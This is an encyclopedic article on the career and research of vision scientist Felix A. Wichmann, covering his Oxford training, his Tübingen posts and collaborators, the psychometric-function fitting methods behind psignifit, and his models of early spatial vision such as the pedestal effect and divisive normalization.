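# Felix A. Wichmann: his career and research, from Oxford psychophysics to neural information processing in Tübingen

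## Education, posts and collaborators

Felix A. Wichmann, a vision scientist, holds the chair of Neural Information Processing at the University of Tübingen in Germany. He trained as an experimental psychologist at Oxford, spent six years in a machine learning department of the Max Planck Society, and has held professorships on the computer science side of two German universities since 2007. He works on statistical methods for perceptual experiments and mathematical models of how people detect and distinguish simple patterns, and he compares human observers with artificial neural networks that recognise objects.

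### Measuring what people see

Psychophysics measures how perception and judgement depend on the physical properties of a stimulus. In a typical experiment, the experimenter shows people faint stripes on a grey screen and varies the contrast, which is the difference in brightness between the light and dark bars. If people are asked whether they see the stripes, their answers depend both on how sensitive their eyes and brain are and on how willing they are to say yes when unsure. A two-alternative forced-choice task largely removes the effect of this willingness. The observer sees two presentations, only one of which contains the stripes, and must say which one. Someone who sees no stripes has to guess, and will be right half the time.

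As the contrast rises, the proportion of correct answers climbs from 50% towards 100%. The psychometric function is the curve relating stimulus strength to the proportion of correct answers, and the threshold is the stimulus strength at which performance reaches a chosen level, often 75%. A low threshold means high sensitivity. These percentages are noisy. If an observer's true rate is 75%, the standard error over 100 trials is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 4 percentage points, so one session may give 71% and the next 79% with no change in the observer. According to the laboratory's research page, *Neuronale Informationsverarbeitung* (University of Tübingen), psychophysicists can usually collect at most a few hundred trials per condition, but most traditional statistical techniques assume much larger samples. Wichmann has worked on this mismatch for most of his career.

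Thresholds measure which differences an observer can detect, but not how things look. To measure appearance, experimenters usually ask people to adjust one patch until it matches another. The laboratory uses both kinds of measurement and studies how they relate. For example, it asks whether Weber's law, the rule that the smallest noticeable change is a constant fraction of the starting intensity, holds for the physical light reaching the eye or for the lightness a person perceives.

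A deep neural network is a many-layered model that learns its task from examples. Each layer consists of simple units, which multiply the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, add them up and pass on a transformed total. Most of the networks that Wichmann studies take the pixels of a photograph as input and output a name for the object in it, such as "dog" or "chair". During training, engineers feed the network many labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following, but an experimenter can test it much as one tests a person, by presenting images and recording which ones it gets wrong.

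### Oxford and Leuven

Wichmann took his B.A. in Experimental Psychology at Oxford in 1994 and won the George Humphrey's Prize for the year's best performance in the final examinations, according to the curriculum vitae on the University of Tübingen's *Felix Wichmann* page. He stayed for a doctorate (DPhil) under Bruce Henning. His thesis, *Some Aspects of Modelling Human Spatial Vision* (Wichmann, 1999), was about contrast discrimination, the ability to tell which of two patterns has the higher contrast.

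He held scholarships from University College, St. Hugh's College and the German National Academic Foundation. According to the University of Tübingen's *Funding* page, he also held a Wellcome Trust studentship in mathematical biology from 1994 to 1998. At Oxford he developed the habit of pairing careful threshold measurements with an explicit mathematical model, and began a long partnership with his supervisor. The Optical Society of America singled out their poster on whether motion blur helps people detect motion at its 1996 meeting, and they were still publishing together in 2007.

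Wichmann then held a Fellowship by Examination, which his CV also lists as a junior research fellowship, at Magdalen College, Oxford, until 2001. He started in either 1998, according to the CV's list of posts and the funding page, or 1999, according to the narrative part of the CV. He and N. Jeremy Hill published their two papers on fitting psychometric functions in November 2001, just after the fellowship, so they probably did much of that work during it.

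The fellowship overlapped with a postdoctoral stay at the University of Leuven in Belgium (2000–2001), in the group of the perception researcher Johan Wagemans, funded by a visiting fellowship from the Flemish research fund. A poster by Robbe Goris, Tom Putzeys, Wagemans and Wichmann won an award in Tübingen in 2008, and the same four later published *A Neural Population Model for Visual Pattern Detection* (Goris, Putzeys and colleagues, 2013). The work with the Leuven group linked the behaviour of observers in contrast experiments, which Wichmann's thesis had dealt with, to the joint activity of many nerve cells. His entry in the University of Tübingen's research portal, *Felix Wichmann*, still lists Leuven as a partner institution.

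### From machine learning to a chair

In 2001 Wichmann moved to Tübingen as a research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. He joined the Empirical Inference Department of Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher. This was probably the most consequential move of his career, because it put a psychophysicist among people who worked on extracting patterns from high-dimensional data. A photograph contains too many pixels for an experimenter to vary one by one, but learning algorithms offered a way to work out which parts of an image drive an observer's answers.

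In the same period, he began using natural scenes as stimuli. He wrote a paper with Karl Gegenfurtner and Lindsay Sharpe on how colour helps people remember such scenes, and the American Psychological Association gave them a Selected Article Award for it in 2002. He and Gegenfurtner then had a German Research Foundation (DFG) grant on the perception of natural scenes from 2003 to 2006.

While still at the institute, Wichmann served as interim professor for psychological research methods at the University of Tübingen's Institute of Psychology (2005–2006). It was his first professorship and covered the design and analysis of experiments, on which he had already published with Hill.

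From 2007 to 2011 he was associate professor for Modelling of Cognitive Processes in the faculty of computer science and electrical engineering at the Technical University of Berlin. He was also a member of the Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience Berlin, part of a federally funded German network. In Berlin he worked with a wider range of data. One project, with Klaus Obermayer and a Dr. Lüschow, concerned "brain-guided" recognition of objects in sensor data. In another, he and Ingo Fründ tried to explain why perception varies from trial to trial by combining reaction times with signal detection theory, the mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence. In a third, he and Ralf Engbert used machine learning to look for the features that keep perception stable when the input changes. Wichmann and Engbert held two more grants from 2014 to 2019, for work on early vision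 and the control of gaze.

The University of Tübingen appointed Wichmann full professor in 2011. He was also an adjunct senior research scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems until 2018, and the institute now lists him as an alumnus.

The chair came with a permanent laboratory. The state of Baden-Württemberg pays for its equipment, running costs, a secretary and several research associates. The physicist Uli Wannek looks after the instruments and servers. His role fits a remark by the vision scientists Roger Carpenter and John Robson, quoted by the laboratory, that experimentation in vision remains "something of a craft as well as a science". Graduating master's students gave Wichmann teaching awards for five consecutive academic years, from 2012/13 to 2016/17. He sat on the editorial board of *Vision Research* from 2011 to 2017 and then on that of the *Journal of Vision*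 until 2022.

His research interests shifted again in Tübingen. An older profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists the features that observers rely on in complex tasks, a model of early spatial vision, and the perception of causality, including whether people can sense "the arrow of time". His current CV lists deep neural networks, which the older profile does not mention, alongside early vision, causality and the perception of lightness in real scenes. His invited talks moved in the same direction. In 2013 he spoke to mathematical psychologists about machine learning methods in psychology, and in the title of his May 2025 keynote in Bern he asked whether deep networks are tools for studying perception or models of it.

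### Present roles

In late 2026 Wichmann still holds the Tübingen chair, which belongs to computer science. The research portal lists him in the Wilhelm Schickard Institute of Computer Science, and his CV lists the Department of Computer Science within the Faculty of Science. Some university pages mention cognitive science because he is also a member of Tübingen's Cognitive Science Center, which coordinates research and degree courses across departments, according to the University of Tübingen's *Cognitive Science in Tübingen*. The centre's member list, the University of Tübingen's *Members*, also puts him under computer science.

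He is a principal investigator in the cluster of excellence "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", a large research programme that the university runs with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He had the same role in its first period, from 2019 to 2025, and the new one runs from 2026 to 2032. The DFG also funds two of his projects from 2025 to 2028 within Robust Vision, a Tübingen research centre that he joined as a principal investigator in 2017:

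- Early vision during eye movements, with Ziad Hafed, Matthias Kümmerer and a Dr. Schwarz. Most classic threshold experiments have observers hold their gaze still, which people rarely do in ordinary life.
- Software and methods for evaluating computational models of vision, with Philipp Berens, Matthias Bethge, Katharina Eggensperger and Jakob Macke.

A grant from Spain's BBVA Foundation supports Wichmann's work with Marcelo Bertalmío in Madrid and Jesús Malo in Valencia on using vision science to overcome limitations of artificial neural networks. The grant runs from 2024 to 2026 according to the funding page, but to 2027 according to the research portal. Part of the money pays for a doctoral student, Maryam Jannati, who is collecting new measurements to test models of early vision.

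According to the same funding page, Wichmann is a full-time tenured public servant of Baden-Württemberg and takes no income or other financial contribution from any cooperation, business or for-profit organisation. Research grants go to the university's central financial administration, not to the professor.

Wichmann is due to lecture in Paris in early March 2027 at "VISION WEEK: brain, mind, and machine", an event of the Université Paris Sciences & Lettres. His laboratory announced the lecture on the University of Tübingen's *News* page on 3 November 2026. That autumn it also announced a *Journal of Vision* paper on early visual processing and a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on the internal geometry of neural networks.

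### Four collaborators

N. Jeremy Hill followed Wichmann through Oxford about a year behind him. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Hill, 2022), he took his B.A. in experimental psychology in 1995, held a scholarship at St. Hugh's while Wichmann was there, and wrote a doctoral thesis on testing hypotheses about psychometric functions, which led to the joint 2001 papers. In 2002 he too moved to the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, where he turned to brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people communicate through recorded brain signals. He is now a research scientist at the National Center for Adaptive Neurotechnologies, whose address in *NCAN Investigators* is a veterans' hospital in Albany, New York.

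Robert Geirhos did his doctorate with Wichmann, at Tübingen and the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, and was first author of much of the work comparing people with neural networks. When he received a European prize for his thesis in 2023, he thanked Wichmann, Bethge and Wieland Brendel above all, as the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* reports. He is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Google Research's *Robert Geirhos* page, and has lately studied whether video-generating models understand physical principles.

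Matthias Bethge is a professor at Tübingen and founding director of the Tübingen AI Center, according to the Falling Walls profile *Matthias Bethge*. He and Wichmann advised Geirhos together and have shared Robust Vision grants since 2021. The first, also shared with Schölkopf, was for research on how people infer causes from what they see. The Bethge Lab has since moved some way from human vision and now studies AI agents that keep improving after their release.

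Wieland Brendel took his first degree in physics and then a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris. He came to Tübingen as a postdoctoral researcher in Bethge's group and joined the collaboration while there. He has led the Robust Machine Learning group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems since 2022 and has been a fellow of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen since September 2023. He and Wichmann jointly supervise the doctoral student Thomas Klein, and the three published two papers together in the first months of 2026. One is listed on the University of Tübingen's *Home Wichmann-Lab* (2026) feed under the heading of human–machine differences in early vision, and the other is about blurring the images that a network receives.

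## Fitting the psychometric function

An experimenter estimates a threshold by measuring the proportion of correct answers at a handful of stimulus strengths, fitting a curve to those proportions and reading the threshold off the curve. In the 1990s researchers commonly fitted a curve with two adjustable parameters, and few reported how uncertain the result was. Wichmann and Hill (2001) set out a complete procedure in two companion papers titled *The psychometric function*, one on fitting the curve and checking the fit, and the other on putting error bars on the result.

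Parts of the procedure had precedents. David Foster and Walter Bischof had applied the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulating an experiment many times, to thresholds in 1987. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger had already estimated the observer's lapse rate together with the threshold and slope. Wichmann and Hill combined these methods, tested them in very large simulations and released the software for free.

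### The curve and its parameters

The data consist of blocks of trials, each at one stimulus strength x. The model gives the probability of a correct answer at that strength:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and represents the sensory process under study. Wichmann and Hill mostly used the Weibull function, F = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), because it describes contrast data well. The parameter α moves the curve along the stimulus axis, and β makes it steeper or shallower.

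The other two parameters, γ and λ, set the function's floor and ceiling. The floor, γ, is the rate of correct answers when there is no signal, which is 0.5 in a two-alternative task. The ceiling is 1 − λ, where λ is the lapse rate, the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is. In a two-alternative task, an observer who misses 4% of presentations by blinking has a λ of 0.02, because half of the guesses are right.

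Wichmann and Hill define the threshold as the stimulus strength at which F reaches 0.5, and the slope as the gradient of F at that point. This threshold corresponds to 75% correct without lapses and 73% when λ is 0.04. They take both values from F rather than ψ because ψ also depends on guessing and lapses, which do not reflect the sensory process.

A computer then searches for the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. A block of n trials with a proportion y correct contributes

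n·y·log ψ(x) + n·(1 − y)·log(1 − ψ(x))

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, and the search maximises the sum over all blocks. Wichmann and Hill let λ vary in this search, but only between 0 and 0.06. A negative λ would mean that people can score above 100%. An observer with a true λ above 0.06, they wrote, "requires extra encouragement or, possibly, replacement".

### What one blink can do

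At the time, many experimenters fixed λ at 0. Wichmann and Hill showed the danger of this with an imaginary observer who does six blocks of 50 trials. The last block has by far the strongest stimulus, and the observer makes no mistakes in its first 49 trials. At that point the fitted slope is 1.045, whether or not λ is free. On the final trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so the score for the block drops from 100% to 98%. The fitted slope then falls to 0.560 if λ is fixed at 0, but barely changes, to 1.062, if λ is free and estimated at 0.014.

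The cause is the second term of the log-likelihood. Under the original curve, the chance of an error at the strongest stimulus is less than one in a hundred trillion, so a single error there contributes about −33 to the sum. If the ceiling is fixed at 100%, the search can make the error more probable only by flattening the whole curve, though the flatter curve fits the middle blocks worse. If the ceiling can drop by 1.4 percentage points, the same error contributes only about −4 and the rest of the curve can stay where it was.

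Wichmann and Hill conceded that the example might look exaggerated, since its last block lies so far from the others. They therefore simulated observers whose true curve they knew, with a threshold of 8.85 and a slope of 0.118. They tried seven ways of placing six blocks along the stimulus axis, six true lapse rates from 0 to 0.05, and totals of 120, 240, 480 and 960 trials. They fitted each data set with λ either fixed at 0 or free, and ran 2,000 simulations for each of the 336 combinations.

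With λ fixed at 0, the fits underestimated slopes by up to 30% and shifted thresholds by up to about 8% of the stimulus range. The bias was largest for schemes with blocks near the ceiling. Collecting more trials reduced the random scatter but not the bias, so the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong value. At 960 trials, the bias was large enough to mislead for every scheme and almost every nonzero lapse rate.

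Letting λ vary reduced the threshold bias to at most 4% of the range. Wichmann and Hill described the estimates as essentially unbiased with 480 or more trials, whatever the sampling scheme. With 120 trials, the fitted slopes were slightly too steep, and Wichmann and Hill concluded that 120 was too few for some schemes even when λ could vary.

They also tried fixing λ at a small value such as 0.02. This worked only when the true lapse rate was within about 0.01 of that value, but in Wichmann's own experiments the fitted λ ranged from 0 to 0.05 even for a single observer. The fitted λ is a poor estimate of how often someone lapses, because lapses are rare and most can't be distinguished from ordinary errors. Wichmann and Hill let λ vary only to avoid biasing their estimates of the threshold and slope.

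### Checking the fit

A fitted threshold is of little use if the curve does not describe the data. Wichmann and Hill measured misfit with the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that reproduces every block exactly and the fitted curve. The textbook test compares the deviance with a chi-squared distribution, but it is reliable only for large samples.

Wichmann and Hill replaced the textbook chi-squared distribution with a simulated one. They treated the fitted curve as the truth, generated 10,000 artificial data sets from it and calculated the deviance of each. If the real deviance exceeds 97.5% of the simulated ones, the curve is an inadequate summary of the data. The difference from the chi-squared test can be large and hard to predict. In one example with six blocks of 50 trials, the chi-squared test failed to reject 59.6% of the data sets rejected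 using the simulated distribution. In another, with 240 blocks of two trials, it wrongly rejected 89.9% of sound data sets. Blocks this small are common in adaptive procedures, which choose each stimulus based on earlier answers.

The errors of a fit can follow a pattern even when its deviance is acceptable. Wichmann and Hill gave two examples from Wichmann's experiments, each with ten blocks of 50 trials and an acceptable deviance. In one, the deviations from the curve correlated at −0.61 with the predicted performance, so the Weibull function had the wrong shape. In the other, they correlated at 0.75 with the order of the blocks, which meant that the observer had improved with practice.

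They also refitted the curve with each block left out in turn, to find probable outliers and blocks with too much influence on the fit. They advised collecting more data at a suspicious stimulus strength before considering deleting any. A fit can also be implausibly good, for instance because the experimenter has removed awkward points without saying so, and they remarked that such data sets appeared in the literature more often than one would hope.

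### Error bars from simulated experiments

An error bar on a threshold should show how much the estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment many times. Wichmann and Hill's companion paper obtains it with a parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit the curve to the real data.
2. Simulate the whole experiment, with the same stimulus strengths and numbers of trials, drawing each answer with the probability that the fitted curve gives.
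3. Fit a new curve to the simulated answers and record its threshold and slope.
4. Repeat the last two steps a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds is a 95% confidence interval.

The alternative, a nonparametric bootstrap, resamples the observer's actual answers. Wichmann and Hill preferred the parametric version because two people with the same fitted curve in the same experiment should get the same error bars. They also recommended a standard adjustment for bias and skew in the simulated estimates.

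The simulations start from the fitted curve, but the true curve lies somewhere nearby. If estimates scatter more widely around the true curve than around the fitted one, the error bars will be too short. Wichmann and Hill therefore repeated the bootstrap from eight other pairs of α and β, arranged in a rectangle around the fitted pair, and kept the widest of the nine intervals. The sides of the rectangle are as long as the 68% confidence intervals for α and β.

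This check exposed a problem with two of the seven schemes for placing trials, which had no block at 95% correct or above. With few trials, their threshold intervals could look acceptable at the fitted values but be more than three times as wide at a neighbouring point. Moving one block from 75% to 95% correct improved one of these schemes on all twelve measures that Wichmann and Hill compared. The two schemes also needed nearly 960 trials to estimate slopes as precisely as the best schemes did with about 200.

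Answers near the ceiling vary less than answers near the threshold, so they constrain the fitted curve more tightly. Lapses also distort these answers most, so the advice on where to place trials depends on leaving the lapse rate, λ, free in the fit.

The choice of F matters less, at least in the middle of the curve, where four common S-shaped functions can look almost identical over the tested range. In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, the choice among them explained 0.13% of the variation in interval width for the usual threshold, but 11.36% for a threshold near 60% correct. These figures concern only the error bars. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2005), in *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function*, found that if the fitted function differs in form from the true one, every parameter except the threshold is estimated incorrectly, so a slope estimate can be wrong even when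 its error bar is stable.

Hill (2001), in *Testing Hypotheses About Psychometric Functions*, used simulations to test how often various intervals contain the true value. The adjusted bootstrap was the most reliable method overall, but its intervals were a little too narrow without the check at neighbouring points.

### The dispute over the lapse rate

Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations on lapses and confirmed that fixing λ at 0 biased thresholds and slopes when observers lapsed. But freeing λ as Wichmann and Hill had recommended still left a significant and systematic bias in both. Prins adds on a laboratory page, *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, that the bias was especially marked when an adaptive method chose the stimuli.

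The documentation for quickpsy, an R package for fitting psychometric functions, describes a similar rerun. It used the same seven sampling schemes and six lapse rates, with 960 trials per data set, and also failed to reproduce the fix for biased thresholds. But it used only ten data sets per combination, compared with Wichmann and Hill's 2,000, so it provides little additional support for Prins's result.

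The Palamedes Toolbox, a rival software package by Prins and Frederick Kingdom, illustrates the mechanism with an example in *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*. A simulated observer who never lapses and has a true threshold of 0 completes 3,000 trials at five stimulus strengths, but gets only about 85% right at the strongest. The best fit has a lapse rate of 0.066 and a threshold of −0.29. Curves with lapse rates of 0 and 0.1 fit these data about equally well and separate only at higher strengths, where there are no trials. The data therefore cannot show whether the observer lapses or needs a stronger stimulus to reach 100%.

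The best remedy is to collect the missing information about lapses. An experimenter can add some trials with a stimulus so strong that any error must be a lapse, or estimate one shared lapse rate from several conditions. In 2013 Prins proposed an adaptive procedure that places trials near the ceiling only when they would most improve the estimate of the threshold or slope.

Prins's simulations strengthened the case against fixing λ at 0, but the claim that freeing λ removes the bias under any sampling scheme is now doubtful. Three of the seven schemes had no block in the region where F exceeds 0.9, and such data constrain λ very little. Wichmann and Hill's own recommendation to include a block at 95% correct or above partly matches Prins's remedy, although they made it to get reliable error bars.

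In a later paper from Wichmann's laboratory, *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that the 2001 simulations used only six lapse rates, none above 0.05, and that these matched the range the fitting method assumed. This made the test easier than real experiments might be. The limitation does not explain why the quickpsy rerun, which used the same lapse rates, gave different results.

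### Bayesian fits and unsteady observers

By then Wichmann had moved away from the bootstrap. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) proposed Bayesian inference instead. A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood of the data with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each parameter value is before the experiment. The result is the posterior, which gives the plausibility of every combination of parameter values given the data. A 95% credible interval computed from the posterior contains the parameter with 95% probability if the model and the prior are right.

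In their simulations these intervals were more accurate than bootstrap intervals, as Schütt and colleagues recount. But the method sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of guided random walk through the possible parameter values. Users had to tune the walk by trial and error and notice when it had failed. Many experimenters stayed with the bootstrap because it was easier to use.

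Both approaches assumed that the chance of a correct answer at a given stimulus strength stays constant and that trials are independent of one another. Real observers learn, tire and lose concentration. In 2011 Ingo Fründ, Valentin Haenel and Wichmann simulated one observer who learned and another whose performance fluctuated. The standard bootstrap and Bayesian intervals were too narrow for both, and real experiments showed both kinds of change. To correct the intervals, the three researchers widened them afterwards by a factor estimated from the leftover scatter around the curve.

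Few researchers were dealing with the related problem of answers that depend on earlier trials. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014) went through the 2011 volumes of *Nature Neuroscience* and the *Journal of Vision* and found 54 articles to which the problem might apply, only one of which included a check and correction for it.

Schütt and colleagues accounted for the extra variability with a beta-binomial model, in which the observer's chance of success varies between blocks, following a distribution with mean ψ(x). A new parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets the spread of this distribution. For a block of n trials, the variance of the proportion correct is 1 + (n − 1)η² times the ordinary binomial variance.

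In the earlier example of an observer with a true rate of 75%, the standard error over 100 trials was about 4 percentage points. If those trials form one block and η is 0.2, it is nearly 10 points, and adding trials to that block cannot bring it below 8.7. Running several blocks can, because the observer's success rate takes a new value in each one.

To avoid the random walk, Schütt and colleagues calculate the posterior on a grid over five parameters: threshold, width (which replaces the slope), λ, γ and η. They use a coarse grid to find the region where the posterior is not negligible, then cover that region with a finer grid of 40 values each for threshold and width and 20 for each of the others. They replace the hard limit on λ with a default prior that makes a lapse rate of 0 the most plausible and higher rates steadily less so. The prior has a mean of about 9%.

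They tested the method on simulated observers with known parameters. With η at 0.2, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 92–97% of cases. With η at 0.5, an extreme setting, coverage for thresholds fell to around 80%. For observers whose threshold drifted or depended on the previous answer, the intervals were sometimes still too narrow, but they did better than the binomial model's.

Schütt and colleagues also refitted 540 data sets from the contrast experiments that Wichmann had begun for his doctorate. The old bootstrap software crashed on 51, while the new software fitted them all. For 63 of the other 489, the two programs' estimates differed by more than 20%. In 45 of these, the data showed a lapse rate well above 5%, the old program's default limit, so the old program had flattened the curve. Wichmann and Hill had warned about the same distortion when the curve's ceiling is fixed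 at 100%; here it was stuck at 95%. Schütt and colleagues inspected the disputed fits by hand and preferred the new ones, but they were judging their own software on data for which nobody knows the true thresholds.

The new method widened the error bars when the data did not behave as the binomial model predicts, whereas the older approach could only reject such data. It left the error bars almost unchanged when the data fit the model. The value of η does not show what caused the extra variability, so experimenters still have to check for learning themselves and should not pool early and late blocks if performance has changed.

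### The psignifit software

Wichmann and Hill's methods spread through psignifit, a free program that likewise moved from bootstrap to Bayesian fitting over successive versions. The original series used maximum-likelihood fits and bootstrap intervals, and its developers froze it at version 2.5.6 in January 2005, according to the University of Tübingen's *Release Notes and Version History*. Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann wrote version 3 at the Technical University of Berlin, adding a Python version and Bayesian fits by random sampling. According to the University of Tübingen's *Psignifit* page, this sampling is not always reliable, which makes the estimates unreliable too in those cases. The laboratory no longer maintains the original series or version 3 and recommends psignifit 4, which implements the beta-binomial model and runs in MATLAB and Python.

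The first Python release of psignifit 4 was a direct translation of the MATLAB code. The developers then rewrote it for version 4.1, and analysis scripts for 4.0 do not work with the later releases, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of psignifit*. The faults they had fixed by version 4.3 included a threshold calculation that had γ and λ in the wrong order. Zito, Künstle and colleagues (2025) released version 4.3 on 29 January 2025, and the release notes describe it as stable and ready for general use.

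Users still have to choose their stimuli with care. The 3,000-trial example from Palamedes used the same default prior for the lapse rate, λ, as psignifit 4, and the data barely reduced the uncertainty about λ.

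## Models of the human observer

A threshold measures how well someone sees a pattern but does not show how the visual system processes it. Wichmann has studied this processing in two ways. With Bruce Henning and later Heiko Schütt, he built models from assumed mechanisms of early vision and tested whether they reproduced people's thresholds. With colleagues in machine learning, he trained algorithms on people's responses to photographs of faces and examined what the algorithms had learned.

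### The pedestal effect

In the contrast-discrimination experiments that Wichmann began for his Oxford thesis, the observer sees two presentations of the same striped pattern, called the pedestal, and has to say which one has a little contrast added to its stripes. A strong pedestal makes the added contrast harder to detect, but a barely visible one makes it easier, by as much as a factor of three, as Henning, Wichmann and C. M. Bird reported in a 2001 talk whose abstract is in the University of Tübingen's *Details 1995-2002*. This improvement is called the pedestal effect. The threshold for detecting the added contrast first falls and then rises as pedestal contrast increases.

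A made-up response curve shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, not a model that Wichmann fitted. Suppose that the visual system's internal response to a contrast c, in arbitrary units, is

R(c) = c² / (1 + c²)

and that an observer can just tell two patterns apart when their responses differ by 0.1.

| Pedestal contrast | Response to pedestal | Contrast that gives a response 0.1 higher | Increment needed |
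|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.225 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.000 | 1.000 |

The curve starts flat, steepens and then flattens again. A pedestal of 0.333 brings the observer to the steep part, where half the increment needed without a pedestal is enough. At a pedestal of 2 the curve has nearly levelled off, and the observer needs three times the increment needed without a pedestal. The curve is too simple for strong patterns, because R never reaches 1 and so no increment would be enough on a pedestal of 3.

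Competing models' predictions differ most at high contrast, where data are hard to get because the eye's optics blur fine stripes. Henning and Wichmann estimated that a grating of 8 cycles per degree of visual angle with 90% contrast on the screen has barely 45% contrast on the retina. So they used pulse trains, rows of thin bright lines. A pulse train is the sum of a basic grating and finer ones, and the basic grating can have more than 100% contrast because the finer ones keep the brightness from falling below zero. On their display, the basic grating reached about 150% contrast, or 75% on the retina. The thresholds again dipped and then rose.

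Even so, Bird, Henning and Wichmann (2002), in *Contrast discrimination with sinusoidal gratings of different spatial frequency*, could not reject Weber's law for the rising part of the curve, because the confidence intervals on its slope were too wide. Wichmann (2003), in *Models of contrast transfer as a function of presentation time*, recalled from the thesis work that the curve's shape also depends on how long the pattern is visible and on the percentage correct that defines the threshold. The chosen percentage matters because the pedestal changes the steepness of the psychometric function as well as its position. Wichmann and Henning therefore argued that only complete psychometric functions could distinguish between the models, which helps explain why Wichmann put so much effort into fitting such functions.

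### Filters that share their activity

Most models of early vision begin with a bank of filters, also called channels. Each responds to stripes within a limited range of spatial frequencies and orientations, as nerve cells in the primary visual cortex do. A filter for fine vertical stripes, for example, responds little to coarse or horizontal ones.

In its simplest form, such a model treats the filters as independent. Divisive normalization links them by dividing each filter's response by the pooled activity of others. Hassan, Wichmann and colleagues (2026), in *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, write this as

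R = γ D₀^(p+q) / (β^p + Σ wₖ Dₖ^p)

Here D₀ is the filter's input, the Dₖ are the inputs to the filters in the normalization pool, and the weights wₖ set how much each one counts. The constant γ scales the response, and β controls where it begins to level off. If the pool contains only the filter itself, with p = 2, q = 0 and the constants set to 1, the formula reduces to the toy curve above. A positive q makes the numerator grow faster than the denominator, so the response to strong patterns keeps rising. The formula also explains how one pattern can hide another that excites different filters. The mask increases the denominator for the hidden pattern's filters without changing their input, so they respond less.

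The toy curve attributes the pedestal effect to the response of a single channel. Henning and Wichmann (2007), in *Some observations on the pedestal effect*, found evidence against this by measuring the effect in visual noise. In one condition the noise covered a broad range of spatial frequencies, and in another it left out a band 1.5 octaves wide centred on the signal (an octave is a doubling of frequency). This notched noise disturbs the channels on either side of the signal and largely spares the channel tuned to it. If the dip came from that one channel, it should have survived, but it almost disappeared. The dip persisted in broadband noise and remained substantial when the noise lay only above or only below the signal frequency.

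Henning and Wichmann concluded that observers mainly get the benefit of a pedestal from channels tuned to other frequencies, which they called off-frequency looking. They had put this more bluntly in a 2006 poster, *The pedestal effect is caused by off-frequency looking, not nonlinear transduction*, where they also rejected contrast gain control (another name for normalization) as the cause. In the 2007 paper they were more careful and only speculated that notched noise works by blocking off-frequency looking. Either way, a response curve that fits an observer's thresholds does not necessarily describe any single channel.

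### Plaid masks

Plaids, which consist of two overlaid gratings at different orientations, also posed a problem for the channel models. In 1989 Andrew Derrington and Henning had reported that a plaid tilted symmetrically around a faint grating hides it far better than expected from the plaid's two components. Wichmann studied this effect in a series of experiments between 1997 and 2001 and reported them at conferences. The University of Tübingen has collected the abstracts.

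In the 1998 experiments with Henning, the signal was a horizontal grating of 3.02 cycles per degree, and the plaid's components lay 15, 30, 45 or 75 degrees to either side of it. Masking peaked at 30 degrees, where a plaid of 25% contrast raised the threshold nearly tenfold. The threshold still rose as much as five- or sixfold when the presentation lasted about 20 milliseconds. A very faint plaid, at 1% contrast, made the signal easier to detect, even when the plaid's components lay 75 degrees away, far outside the range that a filter for horizontal stripes should respond to.

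With D. J. Tollin, Wichmann had already tested several explanations. Masking did not depend on how the stimuli varied over time or on how the stripes of mask and signal lined up. This counted against adaptation, in which the visual system loses sensitivity during prolonged viewing, and against the idea that an early distortion creates a false pattern resembling the signal. Some plaids hardly masked the signal at all. Wichmann and Tollin took this as evidence against normalization by a pool that sums activity across all orientations, because those plaids should have added to the pooled activity and been effective masks. A pool with unequal weights would be harder to rule out, but in 1998 Wichmann and Henning wrote that no current model could fully account for their data. In 2001 Wichmann tried plaids placed asymmetrically around the signal, which also masked it in ways that neither their components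 nor the coarser pattern formed by the overlap could explain.

### A model that takes images as input

Most models of this kind take a description of the stimulus as input, such as "a grating of 3 cycles per degree at 10% contrast", so they make no prediction for a photograph. The model in Schütt and Wichmann (2017), *An image-computable psychophysical spatial vision model*, instead takes the luminance of an image, passes it through channels tuned to spatial frequency and orientation, and normalizes the results. To predict whether someone can tell two images apart, a researcher can run the model on both and compare the outputs.

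In *A modular image-computable psychophysical spatial vision model* (2024), Reichert and Wichmann write that the model accounts for data on contrast detection, contrast discrimination, and masking by oblique gratings and natural images. They do not list plaid masks. The model also produces a sparse code, in which only a few units respond strongly to any one image. In the dissertation *Modelling Early Spatial Vision and its Influence on Eye Movements* (2018), Schütt writes that the model fits classical data as well as more abstract models do, and describes its fit to natural-image masking data as sensible.

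Because the model accepts any image, researchers can use it outside threshold experiments. In *Disentangling bottom-up vs. top-down and low-level vs. high-level influences*, Schütt, Rothkegel and colleagues (2018) used its output to predict where people look. They recorded nearly half a million fixations from 105 people memorising 90 photographs and ten people searching natural scenes for small artificial targets over eight sessions each. They compared predictions from simple features such as contrast with those of DeepGaze II, a neural network model that also draws on information about objects.

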